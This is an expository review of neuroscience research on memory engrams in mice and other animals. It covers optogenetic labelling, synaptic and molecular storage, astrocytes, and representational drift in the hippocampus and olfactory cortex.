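Most of these experiments treat everything that happens during training as a single event. Pouget, Morier and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, used a faster label to separate parts of the training. An active neuron takes in calcium, and their label marks a cell only if its calcium is high while blue light shines on it, so they could label cells for a few seconds at a time. They used a camera and software to detect when a mouse was freezing and switched the light on or off to match.

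Researchers labelled CA1 cells in four groups of mice. They labelled cells that were active before the first shock in twelve mice, during the shocks in eight, while the mouse froze after the shocks in fourteen, and while it was not freezing after the shocks in eight. The next day they put the mice in a harmless box and activated the labelled cells. The mice froze only if those cells had been active during the shocks or during freezing. All four groups had similar proportions of labelled cells, so the number of cells does not explain the difference.

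The silencing experiment gave the same result. In the original training box, silencing the shock cells or the freezing cells reduced fear, but silencing either of the other two kinds did not. Some groups were small, with four mice for the shock cells and six for the freezing cells, so this result needs repeating.

Pouget and colleagues also tested whether activating the cells causes freezing regardless of learning. They labelled cells in mice that were shocked as soon as they entered a box, too soon to learn to fear it. Activating these cells the next day did not make the mice freeze. They also labelled cells while mice froze at a threatening object passing overhead, an instinctive reaction that left no fear of the box. Activating those cells did not cause freezing either. The cells therefore seem to produce freezing only if they were active while the mouse was learning.

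The results for the cells active before the shocks are harder to explain. A mouse needs the time before the shocks to learn what the box is like, and mice learned poorly when the researchers silenced CA1 during that period. If these cells stored a representation of the box that the shocks then made frightening, activating them should have produced fear, but it didn't. Pouget and colleagues suggest that the shocks change which CA1 cells represent the box. The cells active beforehand would then be necessary for learning but would not be part of the lasting memory.

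This fits poorly with a simple version of Liu's explanation, in which hippocampal cells represent the box and the amygdala adds the fear. But Liu worked in the dentate gyrus, and the two parts of the hippocampus may behave differently.

### Which tests the experiments pass

The mouse experiments pass three of the four practical tests that Mace describes: observation, negative alteration and positive alteration. In the observation test, cells active during learning are active again during recall more often than chance predicts. In the negative test, killing or silencing these cells, but usually not others, weakens the memory's effect on behaviour. In the positive test, activating these cells produces fear in a place the mouse otherwise treats as safe, although the fear is usually weaker than normal.

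They pass the fourth test, integration, only in part. The findings agree across many laboratories, methods and brain regions, but researchers have not settled what each group of cells contributes or what in them stores the information. In place of integration, *Memory engrams* lists mimicry, giving an animal a memory of something that never happened. Ramirez's experiment partly passes this test. Vetere's passes it more fully, though by activating sensory fibres rather than creating the engram directly.

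The labels also help meet the requirement of re-identification, which is that researchers can recognise the same vehicle later. Within one mouse, the labels show directly which cells were active during learning. They do not show which cells correspond to these in another mouse, and the cells that take part in a memory may change over longer periods.

Josselyn, Köhler and Frankland concluded in 2015 that researchers could claim to have found the engram and learned to control it. The evidence for persistence and ecphory is good. The evidence for dormancy is less direct, because researchers infer it from what happens when they later activate or silence the cells. The evidence for content is the weakest of the four, as Josselyn and her colleagues acknowledged, because the behaviour measured was so simple.

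### How much freezing can reveal

Freezing alone doesn't show what a mouse remembers, or whether it is simply afraid, but the controls narrow the possibilities. Ramirez's mice feared the box whose cells the light had activated and not another one, so they had at least learned something about a particular place. In 2014 Roger Redondo, Tonegawa and colleagues showed that the link between dentate cells and fear can change. They labelled cells while male mice received shocks, and the mice then avoided an area where light activated those cells. The researchers next activated the same cells while the males spent time with females. Afterwards, the mice preferred the area where the light came on. Amygdala cells labelled during the shocks did not switch. This suggests that the dentate cells represent something about the setting, which a mouse can come to like or fear, while the amygdala cells are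 more closely tied to whether the setting is good or bad.

Even so, researchers can tell little about how much a mouse recalls from whether it approaches or avoids a place. Josselyn, Köhler and Frankland suggested using tasks in which animals must remember the order of several smells. If activating labelled cells made a rat choose correctly according to a particular order of smells, those cells would have to carry much more than a sense of danger.

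### Whether the light imitates normal recall

Light makes the labelled cells fire together at a fixed rate, usually for minutes. In ordinary recall, cells fire at different times and rates, and the order of firing may carry some of the information. The artificial pattern may therefore produce fear in a way the brain never does on its own.

Some of the failures support this concern. Ramirez and colleagues could not create a false memory by activating CA1 cells with the method that had worked in the dentate gyrus. They suggested that CA1 relies more on the timing of firing and less on which cells fire. The cells activated by different boxes also overlapped by 30 per cent in CA1, compared with about 1 per cent in the dentate gyrus. But later studies found that CA1 responds better to 4 flashes of light a second than to the 20 that work well in the dentate gyrus. Ohkawa and Pouget also both obtained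 effects by activating CA1. The flash rate may therefore partly explain the original failure.

How widely researchers activate the cells may also matter. In 2012 Aleena Garner, Mayford and colleagues labelled cells throughout the forebrain while mice were in one box, then used a drug to activate those cells while the mice received shocks in a second box. The mice later showed fear only when they were in the second box and the drug was activating the cells labelled in the first. They seemed to have learned to fear the combination, whereas Ramirez's mice, which had fewer cells activated, by only a few minutes of light, learned to fear each box separately.

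Artificial recall shares some properties with natural recall. In Liu's experiment, activating the dentate cells produced about as much activity in the next part of the hippocampus as returning the mice to the training box did. Natural recall can make a memory temporarily vulnerable to drugs that block protein production, and Jieun Kim, Han and colleagues found the same vulnerability in 2014 after artificially activating amygdala neurons.

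Pouget and colleagues found a larger discrepancy when they recorded CA1 cells in nine mice during natural recall. The shock and freezing cells were no more active than the other two groups, although only these cells could drive recall when the researchers activated them. Unlike the other groups, the freezing cells remained coordinated in their activity. Activating a group of cells can therefore show that they are able to produce recall, but not how the brain normally uses them.

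### Whether recall reveals what the brain stores

In a 2018 paper on optogenetics, the philosopher Sarah Robins draws on Semon's distinction between the engram (the stored memory trace) and ecphory (its retrieval). Researchers usually learn about a stored memory only when an animal recalls it, so if the animal fails, they can't tell whether the memory is gone or the cue failed to retrieve it. Optogenetics lets them trigger recall with light instead of the usual cue. But the distinction also limits what these experiments show, because triggering recall doesn't reveal what the brain has stored.

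The labelled hippocampal cells could work like an entry in a library catalogue, which leads a reader to a book but does not contain its text. Without the entry, the book might be impossible to find. In 1986 Timothy Teyler and Pascal DiScenna proposed that the hippocampus holds this kind of index to patterns of activity in the cortex. On their theory, silencing hippocampal cells should prevent recall and activating them should produce it, as the experiments found. An index is itself a lasting trace of an experience, so there would still be an engram in the hippocampus, but most of the memory's content would be in the cortex.

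A defender of engram cells can also point to memories that seem lost. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* describes an experiment by Axel Guskjolen and colleagues in which adult mice no longer showed a fear they had learned as infants. Activating the dentate cells that had been active during the learning brought the fear back. Something must have lasted in the brain even though ordinary cues no longer triggered the fear. Robins herself argued in 2016 that Ramirez's false memory is a problem for the view that people build memories from a general store of information without keeping a trace of each event.

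The activated cells must be connected to the lasting trace of the memory, but that trace could be in the cells themselves, in their connections with one another, or partly in the brain regions they activate. Activating the cells with light can't show which, because it makes the whole cell fire.

### Causing recall and determining what the mouse recalls

The philosopher Jonathan Najenson (2025) objects that a causal effect is not the same as causal specificity. James Woodward illustrated this distinction in 2010 with a radio. The power switch and the tuning dial both affect what a listener hears, but the switch only turns the sound on or off, while the dial selects the station. If engram cells carry the content of a memory, changing which cells are active should change what the mouse recalls, as turning the dial changes the station.

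Most of the experiments compare only two outcomes, more freezing or less, and would give the same results if the cells simply turned fear on or off. Ramirez's experiment gives some evidence of specificity, because activating the cells from box A made the mice fear A and activating those from box C made them fear C. But it only distinguishes between two whole boxes, and doesn't show that the cells specify anything finer, such as where in the box the shock came or what the box smelled like.

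In a stronger test, researchers would change the active cells in small steps and predict how the memory would change each time. Vetere's experiment comes closer than most, since the researchers chose both the smell the mice would react to and whether they would approach or avoid it. But they did so by controlling the signals the mice learned from. Nobody has yet changed one chosen detail of a mouse's existing memory by altering some of its engram cells.

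## Synapses, molecules, cell groups and astrocytes as the stored trace

The experiments with light do not show which part of an engram cell changed during learning. A neuron in the hippocampus has thousands of synapses and contains molecules that might record its past activity. Astrocytes surround the synapses. These star-shaped cells do not fire spikes, but they respond to neurons and influence them. Researchers have proposed each of the three as the place where a memory is stored.

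Tomás Ryan of Trinity College Dublin points out in the Kavli Foundation's *How is Memory Stored Within the Brain?* that even mundane memories can last a lifetime. Yet the brain replaces most of the proteins in a synapse within weeks. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* calls it a central challenge for neuroscience to explain lifelong memories in terms of molecules.

### Stronger and weaker synapses

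At many synapses in the hippocampus, long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening that Bliss and Lømo discovered, depends on two kinds of receptor in the receiving neuron. Both respond to glutamate, a chemical released by the sending neuron. AMPA receptors open at once and excite the receiving neuron. NMDA receptors let in calcium only if that neuron is already strongly excited, because otherwise magnesium blocks them. The calcium starts reactions that add AMPA receptors to the synapse, so the next release of glutamate has a larger effect. The spine, a tiny bump on the receiving neuron where the synapse sits, often grows too. Since the calcium enters only when both neurons are active, the mechanism follows Hebb's rule. Slow, repeated stimulation can have the opposite effect, long-term depression.

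Drugs that prevent potentiation impair learning. In 1986 Richard Morris and colleagues found that rats given an NMDA blocker had trouble learning where a platform was hidden in a pool. But *Distinct spatial distribution of potentiated dendritic spines* notes that such experiments test how animals respond to natural cues, and that a poor response does not show which stage of memory the treatment disrupted. Changing the synapses after the animal has learned is more informative.

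In *Engineering a Memory with LTD and LTP* (2014), Sadegh Nabavi, Roberto Malinow and colleagues made the nerve fibres that carry sound signals to a rat's amygdala sensitive to light, then used flashes on those fibres in place of a tone. After the researchers paired the flashes with shocks, the rats feared the flashes. Slow stimulation of the same fibres, which weakens their synapses, removed the fear, and rapid bursts, which strengthen them, brought it back. Malinow says in Engineering Evil's *How to erase a memory — and restore it* (2014) that his group can form, erase and reactivate a memory at will. "Erase" is probably too strong, because the rapid bursts did not make rats afraid if the flashes and shocks had never been paired, so some effect of the original pairing must have survived the weakening.

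Akiko Hayashi-Takagi, Haruo Kasai and colleagues (2015) targeted individual spines. They gave mice a protein that collected in recently grown spines and shrank them under blue light. The mice learned to balance on a rotating rod, and shrinking the spines that had grown during this training disrupted the skill. Shrinking spines that had grown in the same area during a different task did not disrupt the skill.

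Synapses may also explain how one group of cells can hold two memories. NovoScriptorium's *Synapse-specific plasticity governs the identity of overlapping memory traces* describes work by Inokuchi's group on two fear memories that shared engram cells. Weakening the synapses involved in one memory reduced that fear and left the other intact. Killing the shared cells would presumably have damaged both memories, so a list of the cells in an engram may not fully specify the memory.

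### Recall after blocked protein synthesis

A mouse needs to make new proteins to keep strengthened synapses strong for more than a few hours. If an experimenter blocks protein production just after fear training, for example with the drug anisomycin, the mouse shows little fear the next day. Neuroscientists usually took this to mean that the brain had never stored the memory in a lasting form.

Ryan, Tonegawa and colleagues questioned this in *Engram Cells Retain Memory Under Retrograde Amnesia* (2015). They labelled dentate cells that were active while mice learned to fear a box, then gave some of the mice anisomycin. In mice without the drug, these engram cells had stronger synapses and more spines than their neighbours. The drug prevented both changes, and the mice froze much less when they returned to the box. But when light activated their engram cells, they froze about as much as mice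 that had not received the drug. Light could still produce full recall eight days after training.

After the drug, engram cells in the dentate gyrus also remained more likely to be connected to engram cells in CA3 than to other CA3 cells. Ryan and colleagues concluded that this pattern of connections stores the memory, while stronger synapses allow ordinary cues to retrieve it. *What is memory?* illustrates the idea with a circuit in which the connections between engram cells are weak after amnesia but still specific.

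*Feedforward inhibition lets protein synthesis inhibitors block natural but spare optogenetic recall* uses a computer model to suggest why weakly connected cells might respond to light but not to the box. In feedforward inhibition, an incoming signal excites both its target cells and other neurons that suppress them. If the target cells' synapses are weak, the suppression can outweigh the excitation. Light avoids this problem by making the target cells fire directly.

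The drug may have left part of the synaptic change intact, so Bong-Kiun Kaang's group at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science (IBS) tested what happens when no part is left intact. They studied connections from the hippocampus to the amygdala using a fluorescent protein split into two halves, one on each side of a synapse, so that only synapses between two chosen kinds of cell glow. *Protein Synthesis Blockade Prevents Fear Memory Reactivation* reports that fear training increased the density and size of synapses between engram cells. Synapses between engram cells and other cells hardly changed, according to Asia Business Daily's *IBS Identifies Synaptic Strengthening Between Engram Cells as a Key Condition*. The group then blocked protein production after training, once or repeatedly.

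| Protein production after training | New synapses between engram cells | Larger spines at those synapses | Recall from natural cues | Recall from artificial activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | Yes | Normal | Normal |
| Blocked once | Mostly kept | Mostly prevented | Weaker | Kept |
| Blocked repeatedly | Prevented | Prevented | Weaker | Weaker |

The middle row matches Ryan's result. The last row suggests that light could trigger recall in his mice because anisomycin had left the new connections intact. Ryan did find fewer spines on engram cells after the drug, but he counted all spines, whereas Kaang's group counted only synapses between engram cells. A cell can lose spines overall and still keep those synapses.

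However, repeatedly blocking protein synthesis is a drastic treatment because neurons need new proteins for much besides memory. Engram cells in poor health might respond badly to light even with their connections intact. A public review of the work on PREreview fairly describes the link between the synapses and recall as a strong association. To show that losing the synapses caused the recall failure, an experimenter would have to remove those synapses without affecting the rest of the cell.

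In their experiments on overlapping memories, Kareem Abdou, Inokuchi and colleagues (2018) also added a second drug, which disrupts established synaptic strengthening, and produced a deeper amnesia than anisomycin alone causes. Using light to activate the fibres that carry sound signals to the amygdala then did not bring back the fear. Situational Intelligence's *Synaptic engram underlies memory* (2026) notes that connections between engram cells in different regions strengthen as a memory forms. This is only observational evidence, but the experiments with light and drugs add evidence from negative alteration.

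Ryan's experiment is therefore good evidence that a memory trace can survive even when the memory can't be recalled. It is weaker evidence against synaptic storage, since a pattern of connections between cells consists of synapses. Ryan disputes that the memory is stored in the *strength* of those synapses.

### Which cells connect to which

If wiring stores the memory, engram cells should be connected to one another more than chance would predict. Kaang's group reported in 2018 that they were. In *Learning Enhances Synapses Between “Memory Cells” in Mice*, Kwon describes how the connections between certain neurons in CA3 and CA1, two neighbouring parts of the hippocampus, grew larger and denser when mice formed a memory.

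Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, examined the same pathway, from CA3 to CA1, with an electron microscope and found no strong tendency for engram cells to connect to each other. They labelled neurons that were active during fear training with an enzyme that is visible under the microscope. A week later they imaged blocks of tissue about 0.05 millimetres across, each containing about 200,000 synapses, and traced the cells' branches with software. Training raised the share of labelled neurons from about 2.5 to 9 per cent. If 9 per cent of CA3 cells are labelled and the wiring is random, their fibres should supply about 9 per cent of the CA3 synapses on both labelled and unlabelled CA1 cells. If engram cells had a strong tendency to connect to each other, the share on labelled CA1 cells would be well above 9 per cent.

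The labelled CA1 cells had almost the same number of spines as their neighbours, and the labelled CA3 fibres had almost the same number of terminals, or boutons. A bouton usually contacts one spine, but some contact several, on different branches. Labelled CA3 fibres had more of these multisynaptic boutons, and more complex ones. Exploring a box without shocks did not produce this growth. The growth also did not depend on whether the CA1 cells receiving the contacts had been active during training, although under Hebb's rule it should have. Uytiepo and colleagues did find larger synapses in some places, so their results do not rule out strengthening.

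One reason for caution is that more than a quarter of the labelled neurons may have had nothing to do with the memory, since about 2.5 per cent of neurons carried the label without any training, compared with 9 per cent in the experiment. Uytiepo and colleagues also deliberately left out a recall test, so they could not tell which labelled cells would have fired again. If only a small share of the labelled cells were strongly connected, the others would have diluted the effect.

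A synapse labelled with the split fluorescent protein glows only if both cells make enough of their half, so an increase in the protein could be mistaken for an increase in synapses. Moharana, Nemat and colleagues (2026), in *GRASPing experience-dependent protein expression signatures enriched for hippocampal engram cell synapses*, used this method in Amsterdam and again found more and larger spines in the same pathway three days after training. But they compared engram cells in trained mice with labelled cells in mice that had stayed in their cages, and they included all CA3 inputs rather than only those from engram cells. Their result therefore supports growth at the synapses of engram cells but doesn't show that engram cells connect preferentially with one another. They also measured the proteins in samples enriched for these synapses. After fear training, 60 proteins were more abundant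 than in other synapses and 103 were less abundant. They offer the list as a source of hypotheses about what maintains the memory.

Wiring can affect recall even if its selectivity varies between regions. Ortega-de San Luis, Pezzoli, Urrieta and colleagues (2023), in *Engram cell connectivity as a mechanism for information encoding and memory function*, found that learning changed the connections between engram cells in the lower hippocampus and the amygdala. Interfering with PSD-95, a protein that helps to organise the receiving side of a synapse, altered these connections and affected the memory's stability. The IBS group found selective growth in the same pathway, so engram cells may connect preferentially with one another there but not between CA3 and CA1.

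Artificial hibernation is a harsher test of synaptic storage, and Kazumasa Tanaka's group in Okinawa induced it in mice after they had learned. According to WPI-IIIS's *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026), the mice lost more than half of their hippocampal synapses and their neurons fired about 70 per cent less, yet their memory was unimpaired. Large spines were as likely to disappear as small ones, which counts against the idea that a larger spine is a more durable record. *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention* (2026) reports that the surviving spines included a group in contact with multisynaptic boutons, which Uytiepo had found on engram cells. Clusters of engram synapses also survived.

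The mice may have kept the memory in that surviving half. A distributed trace can still work after losing some of its parts, as Hopfield's network does. The experimenters also tested the memory after the mice had woken, and TSN's *Стереть воспоминания — непросто* ("Erasing memories is not easy") reports that lost connections returned within a day. It also mentions the suggestion that clustered synapses store the information while the others give access to it. Live Science's *Memory may not work how we thought* reports Tanaka's view that his results do not argue against long-term potentiation. However, they are evidence against a simple relationship between the number of synapses and the amount remembered.

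Technology Networks describes an IBS experiment in which researchers removed some of the synapses in mice before training them, and the mice remembered better both two days and 23 days after the training. Because the removal came before the learning and seems to have left the remaining synapses readier to change, the result is better evidence of how a circuit acquires a memory than of where it stores one.

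### Molecules inside the neuron

Randy Gallistel, a psychologist at Rutgers University, thinks synapses are unsuited to storing what animals know. A rabbit that learns to blink before a puff of air has learned the interval between a tone and the puff, and an ant walking home relies on a distance and a direction. The brain has to retrieve these quantities to calculate with them. If a synapse grows stronger both with more pairings of tone and puff and with a shorter interval between them, ten pairings at one interval could leave it as strong as thirty at a longer one. The brain could not then work out the interval from the synapse's strength.

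Molecules such as RNA can easily store a number. Each position in the chain can take one of four forms, or two bits, so five positions can distinguish 4⁵ = 1,024 intervals. Cells already copy RNA and read it to make proteins and control genes, but nobody has found a process that writes a learned interval into RNA or uses the stored interval to time a blink.

Defenders of synapses reply that a single synapse does not have to store the interval between the tone and the puff. If different fibres are active at different moments after the tone, learning can change the synapses of whichever fibres are active just before the puff. The interval is then stored in *which* synapses changed.

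Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues at Lund University tested this explanation in *Memory Trace and Timing Mechanism Localized to Cerebellar Purkinje Cells* (2014). Purkinje cells are the output cells of the cerebellar cortex, and they normally hold back the blink. During training, they learn to pause at the right moment, which releases it. In ferrets, the researchers replaced the tone with electrical stimulation of the fibres that reach these cells, so that no sequence of different fibres could mark the time. The cells still learned pauses suited to the interval, a fraction of a second. The pauses remained when the researchers blocked inhibition from neighbouring cells.

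This is the best evidence for a memory inside a single neuron, and it involves part of the same learned blink that Thompson traced to the cerebellum. But the memory is of one short interval, most of the evidence comes from the Lund laboratory, and the molecule that sets the length of the pause is unknown. Even if the cell stores the interval, something else has to determine which tone starts the pause, and synapses could do that.

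Experiments on the sea slug *Aplysia* appear to show memory moving from one animal to another. David Glanzman's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave slugs shocks to the tail, after which a light touch made them withdraw their siphon (a fleshy spout) for about 50 seconds instead of about one. *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization in Untrained Aplysia* (2018) reports that untrained slugs injected with RNA from the shocked slugs withdrew their siphon for about 40 seconds. RNA from unshocked slugs had little effect. Blocking the enzymes that put chemical marks on DNA prevented the change, which suggests that the RNA altered gene activity.

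The slugs showed sensitisation, a general increase in responsiveness after something harmful, rather than learning that a particular signal predicts a shock. The RNA could therefore have made neurons more excitable, as a hormone might, without carrying a record of the event. The result also rests largely on Glanzman's own laboratory, and claims of this kind have a poor history. In 1966 researchers from several laboratories reported in *Science* that they could not transfer learning between rats by injecting RNA.

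An earlier experiment from Glanzman's group more directly challenges the idea that synapses store memory. Shanping Chen and colleagues (2014) grew sensory and motor neurons together in a dish and gave them a chemical that imitates the effect of the shocks. The neurons formed new connections. When the researchers reversed this change, the number of connections returned to its earlier level, but some of the original connections were gone and some of the new ones remained. In living slugs, a reminder could bring the memory back after a similar reversal. Something other than those particular connections had apparently kept the memory. Glanzman suspects a change in the cell nucleus.

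Flatworms called planarians can grow a new head and brain after decapitation. Tal Shomrat and Michael Levin (2013) let planarians feed for several days in dishes with a rough floor, cut off their heads and let new ones grow for about two weeks. Worms that had known the rough floor then started feeding there sooner than worms that had not, but only after all the worms had a short refresher session. The worms remembered only that the surface was familiar, and they showed this by relearning faster. The nerve cords run the length of a planarian's body and survive decapitation, so they could hold the trace, and it need not be a molecular code. James McConnell had made similar claims in the 1950s and 1960s, but other laboratories often failed to reproduce his results or explained them by sensitisation. Shomrat and Levin automated the training and testing to avoid some of the earlier problems, but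 their finding still lacks solid independent replication.

None of these experiments involves a memory as rich as a mouse's memory of a box, but they make it likely that neurons store more information internally than the synaptic theory requires. In *The Molecular Memory Code and Synaptic Plasticity* (2023), Samuel Gershman of Harvard takes Gallistel's arguments seriously but gives each mechanism a role. Molecules inside the cell would hold long-lasting knowledge about how the world works, and synapses would hold the brain's current guesses about the causes of what it observes. *A computational framework for epigenetic plasticity in memory* presents a computer model with different roles, in which synapses decay and changes in gene regulation compensate for the loss. Models like these show only that the mechanisms could work together.

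### Astrocytes

Astrocytes respond to nearby neurons with changes in calcium and can release substances that affect synapses. *Are parts of the memory trace found in the 'astroengram?'* (Brzostowicki, 2026) describes attempts to apply the tests for engram cells to astrocytes. Marta Navarrete's group in Spain trained mice to associate a flash of light with sugar water from dispensers on either side of a chamber. They labelled astrocytes that were active during the training in the nucleus accumbens, which processes reward. Activating these astrocytes later made the mice favour their preferred dispenser more strongly, and silencing them made the mice split their visits more evenly. Benjamin Deneen's group in Texas labelled astrocytes in the hippocampus during fear training. Activating them days later made mice freeze in a room where they had never received a shock.

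Navarrete concludes that astrocytes are both necessary and sufficient for memory. Jun Nagai of the RIKEN Center for Brain Science, whose work she cites, thinks it is "too early to say astrocytes are part of the engram". In his experiments, fear training increased the number of receptors for stress signals in some astrocytes of the amygdala, but the activity gene *c-fos* switched on in astrocytes only when the mice returned to the box. This fits the idea that astrocytes help neurons to retrieve a memory, or keep it consistent from one recall to the next. Nagai points out that no experiment has cleanly turned a memory on or off by manipulating astrocytes, as experiments have by activating or killing neurons. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* likewise calls the findings on astrocytes preliminary by comparison.

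Activating astrocytes may produce fear only because it activates the neurons around them. Researchers could test this directly by activating the labelled astrocytes while silencing those neurons. Ciaran Murphy-Royal of the University of Montreal expects that the mice would not freeze, since neurons drive the freezing. That result would not rule out astrocytes holding part of the memory, because they could still need neurons to express it. If the mice did freeze, they might only be frightened in general. Murphy-Royal's group found that mice with fewer stress receptors on astrocytes in the amygdala became fearless enough to peer over the edge of a high platform, which suggests that astrocytes affect general fearfulness. Researchers would therefore have to check that a mouse froze only at a cue it had learned to fear.

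The tools for studying astrocytes are also less reliable than those for neurons. Calcium signals pass between astrocytes through connecting channels, so activating a chosen group may also activate its neighbours. In Nagai's study, the astrocytes' calcium response lasted no more than about two weeks, which Murphy-Royal thinks may be too short for a memory that lasts a lifetime. Steve Ramirez, whose experiments did much to establish neurons as engram cells, would still "bet the house" that astrocytes play a causal role in memory. They could do so without storing anything, by controlling whether a memory can be recalled.

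### Defining the engram by what it does

Mace and colleagues define an engram by a recurring pattern from learning to later behaviour, which they call a "causal motif". Synapses, molecules or groups of cells could all realise this pattern. They argue that experiments on cells and molecules are indispensable, but that intervening on a cell does not show that the explanation lies in the cell. Like a flock of starlings, a group of neurons may have properties that none of its members has. They recommend combining several models of memory within a broader theory rather than choosing one in advance.

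Researchers already identify engrams by their effects on memory. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* states that a group of active neurons counts as an engram only after experimenters have shown, by silencing and reactivating it, that it drives memory.

The philosophers David Colaço and Jonathan Najenson, in *Where Memory Resides* (2023), question whether the molecular and synaptic models are rivals. Two models compete only if they are meant to explain the same thing. RNA that makes a sea slug more sensitive to touch and synapses that make a mouse fear one box and not another could both be real traces, of different kinds of memory. For the timing of the learned blink, though, the models do conflict. The interval is stored either inside the Purkinje cell or in the pattern of changed synapses, and the Lund experiment was informative because it tested one explanation against the other.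 Even if a definition of the memory trace allows for both, it is still worth asking which one the ferret uses.

Applying the causal definition to Ryan's amnesic mice makes the disagreement clearer. Ordinary recall needs a causal chain from the box to the engram cells and then to freezing. Anisomycin weakens an early link, and the light acts after that link. One can then say which links survived without deciding which one is "the memory". But the definition needs further limits, because a shock that injured a mouse's paw would also connect the training to how the mouse later walks, and an injury is not an engram. To exclude injuries, the definition presumably has to require that the pattern carry information about the event that the animal can use, which brings back the problem of content. Mace and colleagues deliberately set aside the related question of what process uses an engram to produce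 an experience.

Accepting this proposal means no longer asking where memory in general is stored, or what every engram is made of. An experimenter can still ask what realises the motif in a particular animal, and the answer may be quite precise, as it was for the rabbit's blink. But under this definition, what realises the motif can change within that animal. If a mouse's fear of a box depends on certain synapses this week and others next month, an experimenter who finds the engram this week still won't know where to look for it next month.

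## Whether the same neurons carry a representation over time

If a mouse's memory of a dangerous box is a particular set of neurons, the same neurons should become active whenever the mouse remembers the box, whether a day or a month later. The labelling experiments support this over a few days. But researchers who record from the same patch of brain for weeks often find that different neurons come to respond to the same place or smell, even though the animal behaves the same way. They call this representational drift.

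Drift is a change in firing, so it counts most directly against the view that a representation is the activity of particular cells. It is weaker evidence about stored structure, because a neuron can stop firing and still keep the synapses it gained during learning. This may have happened in Guskjolen's mice, which seemed to have forgotten a fear they learned in infancy.

### How researchers measure drift

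To compare activity across days, researchers have to find the same neurons again. Many use two-photon imaging, watching neurons under a microscope through a small window in the skull. The neurons contain a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell. Other researchers leave electrodes in place and recognise each neuron by the shape of its spikes.

Researchers can then measure how far the activity of the whole population has changed. Suppose two neurons fire 8 and 2 times a second when a mouse smells banana on day 1, and 3 and 7 times a second on day 20. Drawn as arrows on a graph with an axis for each neuron, these responses are 53 degrees apart. An angle of 0 would mean the neurons' relative firing had not changed. With hundreds of neurons, an angle near 90 degrees means the responses on the two days are unrelated. Researchers often calculate the correlation between the two lists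 of firing rates and convert it into an angle.

Neurons vary in their response to the same smell even within one morning, so a change across days counts as drift only if it exceeds this variation and accumulates. If responses only varied around a fixed average, the responses on day 30 would be as similar to day 1's as the responses on day 10 are.

Another method is to train a decoder on one day's recordings and test it on another's. If the old decoder fails after some weeks but a newly trained one works, the neurons still carry the information, but in a different form. *Drift and stability in memory-related activity of hippocampal neurons*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports that an animal's position could be decoded accurately from CA1 activity within a session, but that the decoders failed across days.

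### Freeman's maps of smell

Long before researchers had most of these tools, Walter Freeman of the University of California, Berkeley, found that the brain's response to a familiar smell could change. *The Physiology of Perception* (Freeman, 1991) describes how he recorded from the olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to receive signals from the nose, by placing a grid of 60 to 64 electrodes on it, usually in rabbits. Each electrode picked up the average excitation of thousands of neurons. When a rabbit inhaled a familiar scent, all the electrodes recorded a wave of nearly the same shape, but its height differed between electrodes. The wave's shape changed from sniff to sniff, but the pattern of heights, which Freeman drew as a contour map, stayed the same for each scent as long as the rabbit's training did not change.

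Freeman trained a rabbit to recognise the smell of sawdust and then banana. When he presented sawdust again, it produced a new map. He concluded that activity in the bulb is "dominated more by experience than by stimuli", since otherwise sawdust would always produce the same map. He thought that whenever a smell became meaningful to an animal, the patterns for all the other smells changed slightly.

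Skarda and Freeman (1987), in *How brains make chaos in order to make sense of the world*, analysed 18 sessions with each of five rabbits. The contour maps differed between two smells in the four rabbits that had learned to tell the smells apart, but not in the fifth, which hadn't learned to. When the researchers changed which smell led to water, the whole set of maps seemed to shift, but the change was smaller than the maps suggest, at only 7 per cent of the ordinary variation between sessions.

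Freeman's finding also differs from drift in the strict sense, because the maps changed after new learning and not simply with time. His electrodes averaged over so many cells that he could not tell which neurons had changed. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb*, a more recent study that imaged single neurons, reports that their responses to smells stayed relatively stable over months, whether the mice were awake or anaesthetised.

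### Weeks of recording in the cortex

In 2017 Laura Driscoll and colleagues reported much larger changes in the posterior parietal cortex, an area towards the back of the brain that helps guide movement through space. They imaged several hundred neurons for a month while mice repeatedly performed a navigation task in virtual reality. According to *Multiple Approaches to the Investigation of Cell Assembly in Memory Research*, which summarises the study, the way a neuron's activity related to the task was mostly stable within a day but changed a great deal over weeks. Different neurons came to carry information about the type of trial and the mouse's position in the maze. The population had similar statistical properties each day, and the information it carried remained stable for more than a week.

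*Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (2020), by Michael Rule and colleagues, reports that researchers have found drift in areas that are essential for a task, long after the animal has learned it, so drift is not limited to areas the animal does not need.

The most thorough measurements come from the piriform cortex, which receives signals from the olfactory bulb. Neuroscientists had thought that activity there determines which smell an animal perceives. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, a preprint published in *Nature* the next year, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days. Every eight days they presented four or eight smells, seven times each. They compared the strength of each neuron's response to each smell between days using R², the share of the variation on one day that responses on the other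 day explain. R² was 0.94 within a day, 0.52 after 8 days, 0.31 after 16 days and 0.08 after 32. Only 2.8 per cent of the neurons kept stable responses throughout.

A decoder gave a similar result. It used the firing in the first fifth of a second after a sniff, and identified 74 per cent of smells correctly on the day it was trained but 33 per cent after 32 days. Guessing would have given 25 per cent. Training the decoder on data from several earlier days did not help. The angle between the population's responses to the same smell on different days grew by an average of 1.3 degrees a day, after the researchers subtracted the variation between trials on the same day.

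The electrodes could have moved and picked up different neurons, which would look like drift. To check for this, Schoonover and colleagues compared the shapes of the spikes. The typical correlation between a neuron's spike shapes on the first and last days was 0.97, against 0.31 between different neurons on the same day. They also gave five mice some smells every day and introduced unfamiliar smells halfway through. Responses to the familiar smells drifted by 0.4 degrees a day and responses to the unfamiliar ones by 0.9. Both figures came from the same neurons in the same sessions, so a change in which neurons were recorded can't explain the difference. Daily exposure slowed the drift only while the exposure continued. In mice that stopped getting the familiar smells every day, responses to both kinds of smell drifted by about 1 degree a day.

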